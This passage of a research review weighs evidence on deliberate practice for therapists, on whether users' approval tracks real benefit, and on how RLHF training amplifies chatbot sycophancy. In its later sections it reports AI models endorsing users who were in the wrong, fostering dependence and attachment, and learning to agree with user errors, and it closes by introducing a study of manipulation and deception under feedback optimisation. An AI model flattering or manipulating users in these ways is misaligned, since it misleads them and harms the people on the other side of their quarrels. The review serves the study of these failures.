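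*Improving responses to challenging scenarios in therapy* (2025) reports a trial with 72 participants. One group practiced with continuing feedback, while the other only reflected on their own responses. The practice group improved, including on scenarios they had not rehearsed, while the control group did not change. The unrehearsed scenarios matter because a therapist could otherwise score well by memorizing a good answer to one angry client. But the control group had neither a coach nor feedback, so the trial can't show whether deliberate practice is better than other training that includes both.

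In all three trials, the researchers tested therapists on tasks much like the ones they had rehearsed. In a real session, a client may still be angry after a good reply, and the counselor then has to decide what to do for the rest of the hour.

### Gains for clients

The evidence that clients benefit is much weaker. *A systematic review of deliberate practice in psychotherapy* (2025) covers 20 studies, only three of which met the current definition of the method. The reviewers considered the evidence too preliminary to support or refute the method's use. Their last search was in June 2023, so they missed some recent trials, but these have not settled the question.

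Lagerberg and colleagues ran one of the few randomized trials that collected ratings from real clients. They assigned 37 Swedish cognitive behavioral therapists to an eight-week online course or a waiting list. Each week, those taking the course spent 55 minutes on role-plays in groups of two or three. One therapist played a client who, for example, had agreed to the treatment but now doubted it was a good fit. Another replied, got comments from the rest of the group, and tried again, up to six times. After each attempt, the therapist rated how hard it had been, and the group made the next one easier or harder.

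The researchers expected clients to report a better working alliance after the course. Instead, ratings fell in the practice group (*d* = −0.40) and rose in the control group (*d* = 0.49). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), so chance may explain it.

The data were also poor. Therapists recruited their own clients, and the researchers obtained ratings for only about 10% of sessions before the course and 6% after it. By the end, 10 of the 19 therapists on the waiting list had failed to recruit any clients, compared with 4 of the 18 in the practice group. If the other nine on the waiting list mostly invited clients they got on well with, their ratings would have risen for that reason alone. The trial doesn't support deliberate practice, and it is only weak evidence that the practice does harm.

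In a smaller 2020 study, also described by Lagerberg and colleagues, Hill and co-workers trained seven doctoral students to talk openly with clients about the relationship between them. The students thought their skills and their alliances with clients had improved, but the clients' ratings of the alliance did not change significantly.

In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo, Saxon and co-workers (2026) measured both therapists' skills and clients' symptoms. They gave nine therapists 32 hours of training and practice over ten weeks, aimed at each therapist's own weaknesses. The therapists' skills improved by a *d* of 2.57, a very large effect, but the study was very small and had no control group. The researchers also compared 79 clients treated during the program with 97 whom the same therapists had treated in the ten weeks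 before it. The share with reliable improvement rose from 58% to 61% for depression and from 65% to 75% for anxiety.

Neither increase was statistically significant. If all the clients counted toward both figures, the 95% confidence interval for the anxiety result would run from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so the program may have had no effect or a large benefit. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because these clients' therapists were still in training.

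Malins and colleagues also tried to automate part of the feedback. Their software identified off-track sessions with about 90% accuracy, according to *Deliberate practice training approach could improve effectiveness of psychological therapy* (2026), an article from NIHR ARC East Midlands, a regional research body that supported the work. Such a tool could let therapists find the sessions worth studying without watching hours of recordings. But few clients agreed to take part, because they had concerns about AI and did not trust the system. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much the automated feedback would help therapists.

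### Practice hours and client outcomes

Advocates of deliberate practice often cite an earlier, non-experimental study. Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Development of Highly Effective Psychotherapists*, ranked 69 British therapists by their clients' results, adjusted for how distressed the clients were at the start. Seventeen of the therapists, with 1,632 clients between them, answered a questionnaire about how they spent their time outside work. Those who spent more hours alone trying to improve their skills had better results. The seven respondents from the top quarter of the ranking reported about 2.8 times as many of these hours a week as the eight others who gave figures.

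However, practice time explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes. Differences between therapists accounted for only about 5% of that variation, and practice would explain about a seventeenth of those differences. The result (*p* = 0.037) would not have remained statistically significant after correction for all four measures of practice that the researchers tested.

The therapists also had to recall their practice hours, and those with poor results were less likely to answer. More conscientious therapists may practice more and also get better results for other reasons. Chow and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and call for replication. Janse and colleagues used the same kind of questionnaire in 2023 and did not find the link, according to Lagerberg and colleagues. This leaves little reason to think that therapists' own estimates of their practice time are a good guide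 to their results.

Trials of deliberate practice would have to be very large to detect a plausible benefit for clients. Suppose that training raises clients' ratings of the alliance by a *d* of 0.5. Lagerberg and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. Even if this were entirely because a better alliance reduces symptoms, outcomes would improve by only 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.14. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that needs

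n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.14²

or 800 clients in each group, if each client sees a different therapist. If each therapist sees 20 clients and the therapist effect is 5%, n rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, to about 1,560. This would require 78 therapists in each group. Malins and colleagues had nine therapists in all, so their failure to find a significant benefit for clients was to be expected even if the training worked.

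### An agency that improved for seven years

The most encouraging long-term result comes from the Calgary Counselling Centre in Canada. *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement* (Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covers seven years, 153 therapists and 5,128 clients. The agency tracked clients' outcomes and used them in staff training, where therapists discussed cases, especially clients who were not progressing. Therapists rehearsed plans for improvement and practised specific skills, and an outside consultant met with them for two hours a month.

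Outcomes improved by a *d* of 0.035 a year, or about 0.25 over the whole period. That is about 4.5 points on the OQ-45, using the standard deviation from the US university center. If differences between therapists account for 5% of the variation in outcomes, the improvement is roughly the gap between an average therapist and one who is better than five in six colleagues. Therapists at the university center had access to scores but no such program, and their results got slightly worse.

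The contrast suggests that therapists can learn from outcome data if their employer gives them time and help to do so. But the agency had no control group, and its clients may have become easier to treat over the years. In *Transforming the effectiveness and equity of a psychological therapy service*, James, Saxon and Barkham (2024) note that the improvement was not due to recently hired therapists, but that it is hard to tell which of the agency's methods worked. Progress feedback alone may have helped clients, even if the therapists learned nothing from the rehearsals.

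James and colleagues tried to separate two such influences at an English public service that had fallen below national standards. They followed 35 therapists who worked there throughout three 18-month periods: a baseline, a period in which managers led an effort to improve results, and a period in which therapists received individual feedback based on the principles of deliberate practice. The share of clients who reliably improved rose in both later periods, but it rose more during the managers' effort. Differences between therapists shrank by more than 60% during the feedback period.

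This result suggests individual practice may help mainly by bringing weaker therapists closer to their colleagues. But the two changes always came in the same order, so the feedback may have worked only because managers had already improved the service. Some of the early gain may also have been a return to normal, because the service attracted attention when its results were unusually bad.

Such programs also take a lot of time. At a training clinic described in *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration*, therapists have three hours of supervision based on deliberate practice each week and must review each client's OQ-45 scores before the session. A busy public service may struggle to free its staff for that long.

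### Rehearsing with simulated clients

Software could reduce the cost by playing both the client and the coach. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), Louie, Shah and colleagues tested this with 94 novices who had less than a year of counseling experience. In text chats, a language model played three clients, including a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to see his children again. Experienced counselors helped write the model's instructions, which included being reluctant to open up and hesitating when the counselor offered encouragement.

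Each novice took a ten-minute test by chatting with one client, practiced with another for 20 minutes, and took a second ten-minute test with the third. The researchers randomly assigned half of the novices to practice without feedback. The others could read feedback from a second model, which the researchers had trained on comments by counseling experts. This feedback identified strengths and weaknesses in each reply and suggested alternatives. Other software measured how often the novices used particular skills in the tests.

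| Share of replies | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points |
| Good reflections of what the client said | +1.4 points | +3.7 points |
| Good questions | +2.4 points | +6.6 points |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 points | −5.5 points |

Novices who practiced without feedback became less empathic. The difference in empathy between them and the feedback group was large (*d* = 0.72), although the feedback group's own increase could have been due to chance. Both groups reduced their poor suggestions by about the same amount.

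Louie and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The simulated clients resisted advice, so both groups gave less of it. But the clients reacted no differently to an empathic reply than to a cold one, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathic. The third client was also less forthcoming, which may have led these novices to ask for information instead. Counselors with real clients may drift in a similar way if they learn only from the reactions they can see.

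The novices who practiced alone also became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings. Compared with their measured performance, they underestimated these skills before practice and slightly overestimated them afterwards. Confidence is therefore a poor test of such training. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* makes the same point about several other studies in which trainees reported how capable they felt. It also describes a university clinic where clients' depression and anxiety fell while supervisors used AI tools, but the treatment or the human supervision could equally have caused the fall.

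The study by Louie and colleagues lasted only 75 minutes and did not test whether the gains persisted or helped real clients. The researchers also trained the scoring software largely on the same expert comments as the feedback model. Novices who followed the feedback were therefore learning to give responses that scored well, which may not be the responses a client would find helpful.

Some participants had doubts about the feedback. One received corrections on six of seven replies and felt nothing would ever be good enough. Another, who had experience with addiction, thought the feedback overemphasized empathy in the veteran's case and said concern should shift to the family's safety. An expert coach might have noticed both problems and changed the exercise.

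### Objections to the method and its evidence

Researchers disagree about what deliberate practice is. *Are We Practicing Deliberately?* (Blümel, Schmidt-Pleines and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading definitions. Miller and Chow's group wants a therapist to look for patterns in the average results of many clients, and to practice only skills that are strongly linked to outcomes. Rousmaniere and Vaz's group lets a therapist start from a single difficult case, and also includes techniques from particular types of therapy. Ben's counselor would meet the second definition, but under the first she ought to check whether angry clients are what holds her results back.

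Blümel and colleagues argue that the two versions share enough features to make research possible, including specific goals, repetition, expert guidance and continuing feedback. They have developed a questionnaire to measure how closely therapists follow these principles, but haven't yet tested whether the answers predict client outcomes.

A loose definition also makes the method hard to refute. The Swedish course used comments from other participants instead of an expert coach, and everyone practiced the same skills. Lagerberg and colleagues suggest this may be why it failed. In *Can "Deliberate Practice" Make Things Worse?*, Chow accepts that it can. Lagerberg's explanation is reasonable, since another participant may praise a poor reply or correct a good one. But advocates can't set aside failed trials for lacking a coach while counting successful ones that depart from the definition in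 other ways. If an expert coach is essential, the method will also be much harder to provide on a large scale.

Lagerberg and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that deliberate practice may not suit counseling, because it works best in fields where teachers already know what good performance is and how to produce it. A violin teacher can hear a wrong note, but in counseling the same sentence may comfort one client and annoy another. Advocates can plausibly reply that a counselor who has rehearsed several responses is better able to switch when the first one fails. But a coach still has to know which responses are worth rehearsing, and so far trials have measured progress mainly by experts' ideas of a good reply.

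Many of the researchers also promote the method. Miller and Chow have written books on it together. Chow's post *A Study on Translating Therapist Skills into Client Improvement* introduces Malins as a co-author of one of them and advertises Chow's workshops. Two of the Swedish trial's researchers wrote the manual its course was based on. It is normal for people who believe in a method to be the first to test it, and this group did publish a result that could hurt sales of the manual. But the failed replication by Janse and colleagues, who had no part in the original study, is a good reason to want more independent tests.

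Vaz and colleagues, who advocate deliberate practice, call the evidence promising but say that much more is needed to show that it reliably improves therapists' skills and clients' outcomes. A related trial may help. *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach* (Gumz, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomized trial at several centers that will train therapists to deal with breakdowns in the alliance during treatment for depression. The training is meant to improve therapists' skills and prevent bad outcomes for patients.

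## Whether what clients like is what helps them

In most trials of deliberate practice, experts judge the counselor's replies. Clients could judge them instead after every session, and chatbot users could rate every reply. If people reliably liked what helped them, their ratings would be excellent feedback to learn from.

### Satisfaction, alliance and improvement

Satisfied clients tend to have improved. *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8* (Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues, 2022) reports on outpatients at a Norwegian clinic who answered eight questions at the end of treatment, such as how far the service had met their needs. Patients whose anxiety and depression had fallen further were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.36. *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items* (Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues, 2023) used a shorter version with 467 patients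 at the same clinic and found a correlation of 0.46. Satisfaction was slightly more strongly correlated (0.53) with how well patients were functioning at work, at home and with other people by the end of treatment.

Researchers have studied the working alliance far more. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that Flückiger and co-workers pooled 295 studies of more than 30,000 treatments and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. Alliance therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

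A simple calculation makes these correlations easier to judge. Suppose someone picks two clients at random and guesses that the one who gave the higher rating also had the better outcome. If ratings and outcomes are normally distributed, which is only roughly true, the chance of being right is

p = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. Tossing a coin would be right half the time.

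| What clients rated | When they rated it | Outcome | Correlation | Chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, eight questions | End of treatment | Fall in symptoms | 0.36 | 62% |
| Satisfaction, four questions | End of treatment | Fall in symptoms | 0.46 | 65% |
| Satisfaction, four questions | End of treatment | Functioning at the end | 0.53 | 68% |
| Working alliance | Usually once during treatment | Outcome at the end | 0.28 | 59% |

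Satisfaction seems to be the better guide, but the comparison is unfair because patients rated their satisfaction when they already knew how treatment had turned out. One of the questions asked whether treatment had helped them deal with their problems. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply a few seconds after reading it doesn't yet know whether it will help.

Many clients also give the highest rating they can. In the 2022 study, the most common score was the maximum of 32 points, given by 10% of patients. In the 2023 study, 14.5% gave the maximum, and Pedersen and colleagues cite figures of 13% and 20% for the Dutch and Spanish versions of the questionnaire. A client who gives full marks after one session cannot show that the next one was better. The same problem may have hidden a difference in satisfaction in the Dutch trial by Bovendeerd and colleagues.

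Patients answer specific questions less generously. In the 2022 study, 87% of patients chose one of the two favorable answers when asked whether they would recommend the clinic to a friend, but only 64% did when asked whether it had met their needs. More than a third said, or came close to saying, that the clinic had left most of their needs unmet, and many of them would still have recommended it.

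### Why a good alliance can be uncomfortable

Clients who are getting better may feel warmer toward their counselor, so improvement could cause a good alliance rather than result from it. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a pooled analysis of the first seven sessions of treatment, which found that alliance and symptoms influenced each other. It also cites evidence that outcomes depend more on a therapist's average alliance than on differences in alliance among that therapist's clients. This counts against the idea that some clients rate everything highly and also recover easily.

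*Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion from 827 estimates of the link between alliance and outcome. The strength of the link depended on how many patients each therapist had in a study, which the researchers used as an index of the therapist's contribution. This held after they accounted for who had rated the alliance and the outcome. Therapists therefore seem to contribute something to the alliance that matters for results.

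The alliance between counselor and client includes agreement on goals and tasks, and a useful task may be unpleasant. Suppose a client is afraid of elevators and the counselor proposes that they ride one together next week. The client may dread the ride and enjoy that session less than any before it, yet agree that it is the right thing to do. If the counselor recommended the stairs instead, the client would be happier that week but still afraid of elevators.

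A good alliance can also survive a bad session. If Ben's counselor had taken his angry complaint seriously, the two of them might have found a better plan than if Ben had stayed polite. Gumz and colleagues plan to train therapists to repair the alliance in this way. A counselor who aimed only for high session ratings would try to stop Ben from complaining.

When counseling takes place in writing, as it does with most chatbots, the alliance may predict satisfaction better than recovery. *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based therapy, found two studies that tested whether the alliance predicted satisfaction, and both showed a strong effect. The alliance's correlation with symptom change was mostly moderate, and was statistically significant for only eight of the 13 treatments with a reported correlation.

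### People follow a chatbot's advice

Researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots that reply in different ways and compare the results, which is much harder to do with human counselors. They can also study stronger forms of approval than a rating, such as users acting on the advice.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

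The advice did not make them feel better than people in the hobby group. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the others (by 0.09), perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. By the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). Between 6% and 8% of participants had developed worse symptoms of anxiety or depression by then, whatever they had talked about.

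The participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to these results. On a five-point scale of whether the advice had made them feel better, those who followed it answered about one point higher than those who ignored it. But the gap was the same for advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may both act on advice and feel better afterwards, whatever the advice is.

The trial doesn't show that personal advice from AI is useless. Both groups talked to GPT-4o, so the results can't show whether either conversation was better than none, and a single session with a human counselor might not have changed participants' well-being either. A filter also made the advice safer by replacing potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, though only 22 participants would have received such a reply without it.

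### Replies that side with the user

Sycophantic advice is a harder test, because it is designed to please. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first examined how common it was, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong. Eleven AI models, including GPT-4o, sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

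The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them talked to a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the other half to one that disapproved. People whose chatbot had endorsed them felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25%. They were also about 10% less willing to apologize, take the first step or change their behavior.

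They also rated the chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to ask it about similar problems in future. This last result is the "dependence" in the paper's title, but it is only a stated intention after one conversation. It would be normal to want to return to any adviser who seemed good.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and sycophantic replies reduced people's willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. Among the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those written after a disapproving reply included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after a sycophantic one. How right people felt did not depend on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it, even though they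 trusted the supposed AI less.

Participants often called the sycophantic replies "objective" or "fair". People who want an outside opinion may therefore believe they got one, and rate the reply well for that reason.

However, the comparison has two problems. First, nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, and making amends isn't always wise. Someone who has left a violent partner, for example, should not be talked into apologizing. Second, Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The gap between the groups could therefore come partly from disapproval making people more apologetic.

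Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral version, which gave several perspectives without taking sides and had any remaining praise removed in a second step. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after a sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. These measures differ from willingness to apologize, but the result suggests that flattery alone may do less harm in a quarrel than the earlier figures imply.

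People still preferred the flattery. In another of these experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective. A developer who counted only the choices would conclude that the sycophantic version was the best, without learning what people liked about it.

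### What changes after days or weeks

A single conversation may be too short for downsides to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore assigned 1,364 US adults to one of the three chatbots or to none for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

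Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, although it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. By the end, they felt almost as understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. They also rated their conversations as more helpful than other participants did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with the people in their lives than users of the neutral version were (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20), though they did not spend less time with others. Ratings of the chatbot would not reveal this lower satisfaction. The researchers had classed the measure as exploratory before the study began, so the result needs replication.

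In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of giving a chatbot information about its user. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had summaries of their previous conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information.

Most of the changes came from repeated use. In all three groups, ratings of the chatbot's closeness, competence and usefulness rose by about 0.15 points a day, and people became more willing to take its advice. Personalization did not make closeness, competence or usefulness rise faster. At first, people with personalized chatbots were less willing to take advice, by 0.34 to 0.39 points, though this gap narrowed over the week in the group with profiles. The early difference can't have come from remembered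 conversations, because there were none yet. The personalized chatbots also had different instructions, which may explain it.

Personalization did affect what people shared and whom they felt comfortable asking for advice. Users whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations revealed more about themselves as the days passed, without noticing it. Both they and users without personalization became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Users whose chatbot worked from a profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a profile seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a person. This is a guess, and the study had no group that went without a chatbot for the week.

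The rise in perceived usefulness is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from ratings. Nobody retrained the chatbot during those five days, yet users found even the version without memory more useful each day. They may have learned to ask better questions, or they may have got used to it. A developer who compared this week's ratings with last week's could think the chatbot had improved when its users had only become more familiar with it.

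Ratings can also fall over a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version was warm, told users about its supposed feelings and showed interest in getting closer to them, while the least was formal and distant. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

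In the first conversation, users found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to four points, because users had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the reserved ones more. Users rated both kinds as equally helpful throughout. They liked a moderately warm model most, and found the warmest off-putting.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the relationship-seeking versions reported being six points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet after four weeks, their emotional health was no different from that of people who used a reserved model, and their social health was not detectably better.

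Kirk and colleagues interpret wanting the chatbot more while liking it less as a sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated that relationship-seeking models produced one additional case for every 23 users. The second figure is more informative, because some people will show the pattern by chance as their mood varies from week to week. Much of the increase in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so they may have been sad to lose the chatbot without being dependent on it. The evidence that early ratings overstate later approval is firmer, since it comes from about 37,500 ratings.

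The topic of conversation mattered too. People assigned to discuss emotional topics relied on the model more than those assigned to discuss politics, but their emotional health was slightly worse after a month (by 0.06 standard deviations). They did about as well as people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. Talking about feelings every day probably did them no harm, but it did not help as much as one might expect, given how appealing people found it at first.

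### When validation helps

None of this means that a counselor or chatbot should withhold sympathy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analyzed discussions from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating, but some who were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. The researchers argue that developers should not try to remove sycophancy entirely.

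The posts show that these people value affirmation, but not that it improves their condition. Others in the same forum described harm. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave statistics about illnesses whenever asked, which kept the anxiety going.

Acknowledging a feeling is different from endorsing an action. A user who has stopped speaking to her sister may be badly hurt, and a reply that recognizes this can make it easier for her to think about what to do next. She does not need to hear that she was right to cut her sister off. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied endorsement and warmth of tone separately, and found that endorsement made people less willing to make amends, while a warm tone did not. A chatbot could therefore be kind without being sycophantic, although users may not rate it as highly.

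AI advice can also be good by more demanding standards than popularity. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with highly rated human comments on 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. The replies and comments were ranked by 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, personal trainers and counselors, without knowing who wrote them. These judges ranked both models above even the top-voted comment, and the models' lead grew when the judges considered which advice would do the most good over several months.

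This is evidence that the advice was more than pleasing, because the judges had no personal reason to want flattery. But they predicted the benefits rather than measuring them, and the researchers concede that "experts" may be too strong a word for them. Length may also have influenced the rankings. In a follow-up with 25 of the posts, the top human comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. Human comments that an AI model edited and expanded to an average of 317 words ranked first overall. Versions that the model edited to follow the judges' suggestions averaged 120 words and ranked last.

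GPT-4o also gave the advice in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where most people followed it but gained no more in well-being than the hobby group. The topics and instructions were different, so the results don't contradict each other. They show that advice can impress informed judges and persuade people to act while its benefit remains unproven.

### When to trust approval

Approval is most useful when the person giving it can see the result. A user who wants help with a difficult letter to a landlord can tell whether the draft says what they meant. A client can tell whether a counselor has misunderstood the problem, and a counselor who ignores complaints about this will lose clients. Low ratings are often more informative than high ones because so many people give high ones by default. But keeping clients does not ensure better outcomes. At the US center that Goldberg and colleagues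 studied, fewer clients seemed to leave early as therapists gained experience, yet outcomes did not improve.

Even a low rating is hard to interpret without knowing the user's reason for it. One user may reject a reply because it missed the point, and another because it raised something they would rather not discuss. Asking users what was wrong would distinguish the two cases, just as asking people why they chose the sycophantic chatbot showed that they hadn't chosen it for its advice.

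Ratings are much less reliable when the drawbacks appear later. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's ratings favored the relationship-seeking model most on the first day, before they could know how they would feel about it after a month. A developer who trained a model on first impressions would make it warmer than its long-term users want. Asking for ratings later would help, but people also misjudge what has helped them, as the participants who credited advice about their hobbies may have done.

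Waiting does not help when the harm falls on someone else. If a chatbot persuades a user that a quarrel was all her sister's fault, she may be content with that advice for years. Her sister, who never gets an apology, has no way to rate it. The sycophantic replies that Cheng and colleagues tested were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the user has less chance of noticing the harm herself.

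Avoidance is particularly difficult for counseling because it does make clients feel better at first. Suppose someone who is anxious about a party on Saturday asks a chatbot for a polite excuse, sends it, and feels better within a minute. The reply would be a success by any immediate measure, including a mood questionnaire that evening. If they ask for another excuse the next month, and another after that, they may give each reply a top rating while their fear of parties grows. A counselor who had persuaded them to go to the party for half an hour would have got a worse rating on Saturday night.

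## What a chatbot learns from users' approval

A developer who trains a chatbot on such ratings will make it more likely to write excuses. Suppose that 80% of users give a thumbs-up to a reply that supplies the excuse, and 70% give one to a reply that encourages them to go to the party for half an hour. Training can turn this small gap into a large change in what the chatbot writes.

### How a small gap in ratings grows

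A model that training pushes too hard toward reward may drift far from its starting point and stop writing sensibly, so the standard method of reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty for drift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this method does to flattery. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the ideal case, where the model is flexible enough and training runs to completion, the result is

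π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the conversation so far and y is a possible reply. π₀(y | x) is the probability, before this training, that the model would write y, and π(y | x) is the probability afterwards. The reward r(x, y) is the score for that reply. β is the strength of the penalty for drift, so the smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from where it started. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) Z(x) scales the probabilities of all possible replies so that they add up to 1.

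Suppose the model at first writes the excuse half the time and the encouragement the other half. The reward is the share of users who approve, and β is 0.05. Training multiplies the probability of the excuse by exp(0.80 / 0.05) and that of the encouragement by exp(0.70 / 0.05). The first factor is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times the second, so the even split becomes about 88 to 12 in favor of the excuse.

Meanwhile, average approval rises only from 75% to 79%. A developer who looks at nothing but ratings will see a slight improvement, although the encouraging reply has become about four times rarer. The size of the change depends heavily on β:

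| β | Excuse | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.10 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1% |

Repeating the training has a similar effect. If the developer starts the next round from the trained model and again sets β at 0.05, the probability of the excuse rises from 88% to 98%.

Developers often have comparisons between two replies instead of thumbs-ups. They use these to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which reply people will prefer. In the most common version, the gap between two replies' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people prefer the excuse 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. With a β of 0.1, the even split again becomes 88 to 12.

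The effect of training also depends on how often the model would have written the excuse beforehand. A model that would write it only 1% of the time would do so about 7% of the time after the same training as in the first example. Shapira and colleagues accordingly find that training adds little sycophancy when the starting model is already confident in its answer. The formula also implies that if people rated the encouraging reply higher, training would make the chatbot more candid by the same factor.

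### How often people reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. When they had more replies to choose from, the selected reply repeated the user's error more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

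Researchers at Meta looked directly at what people had chosen. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far each reply in three public datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. (The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of test items.) The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less so:

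| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that raters simply teach models to flatter, is too broad. A model could still learn the wrong lesson from good data. If most users in a dataset are right, agreeing will usually earn a high reward, and the model may learn to agree whether or not the user is right.

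The result for Chatbot Arena is more worrying for anyone who wants to learn from users. Voters there judge replies to their own messages, as people always do when they give a chatbot a thumbs-up. These voters favored agreement most clearly on mistaken claims about morals and relationships, topics that often come up in counseling. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate replies to their own prompts are more biased than independent raters because they share whatever misconception the prompt contains, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test this.

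Replacing users' ratings with an AI judge's does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness penalized replies that challenge the user's position, and those for social harmony favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with 20 such sets of instructions, and again with sets that rewarded the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. Still, the gap grew steadily from 0.3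 points at step 10, and a developer of a counseling chatbot might well choose supportiveness as a goal.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

The most detailed experiment on user approval came before most of this work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to please simulated users, including in therapy-like conversations.

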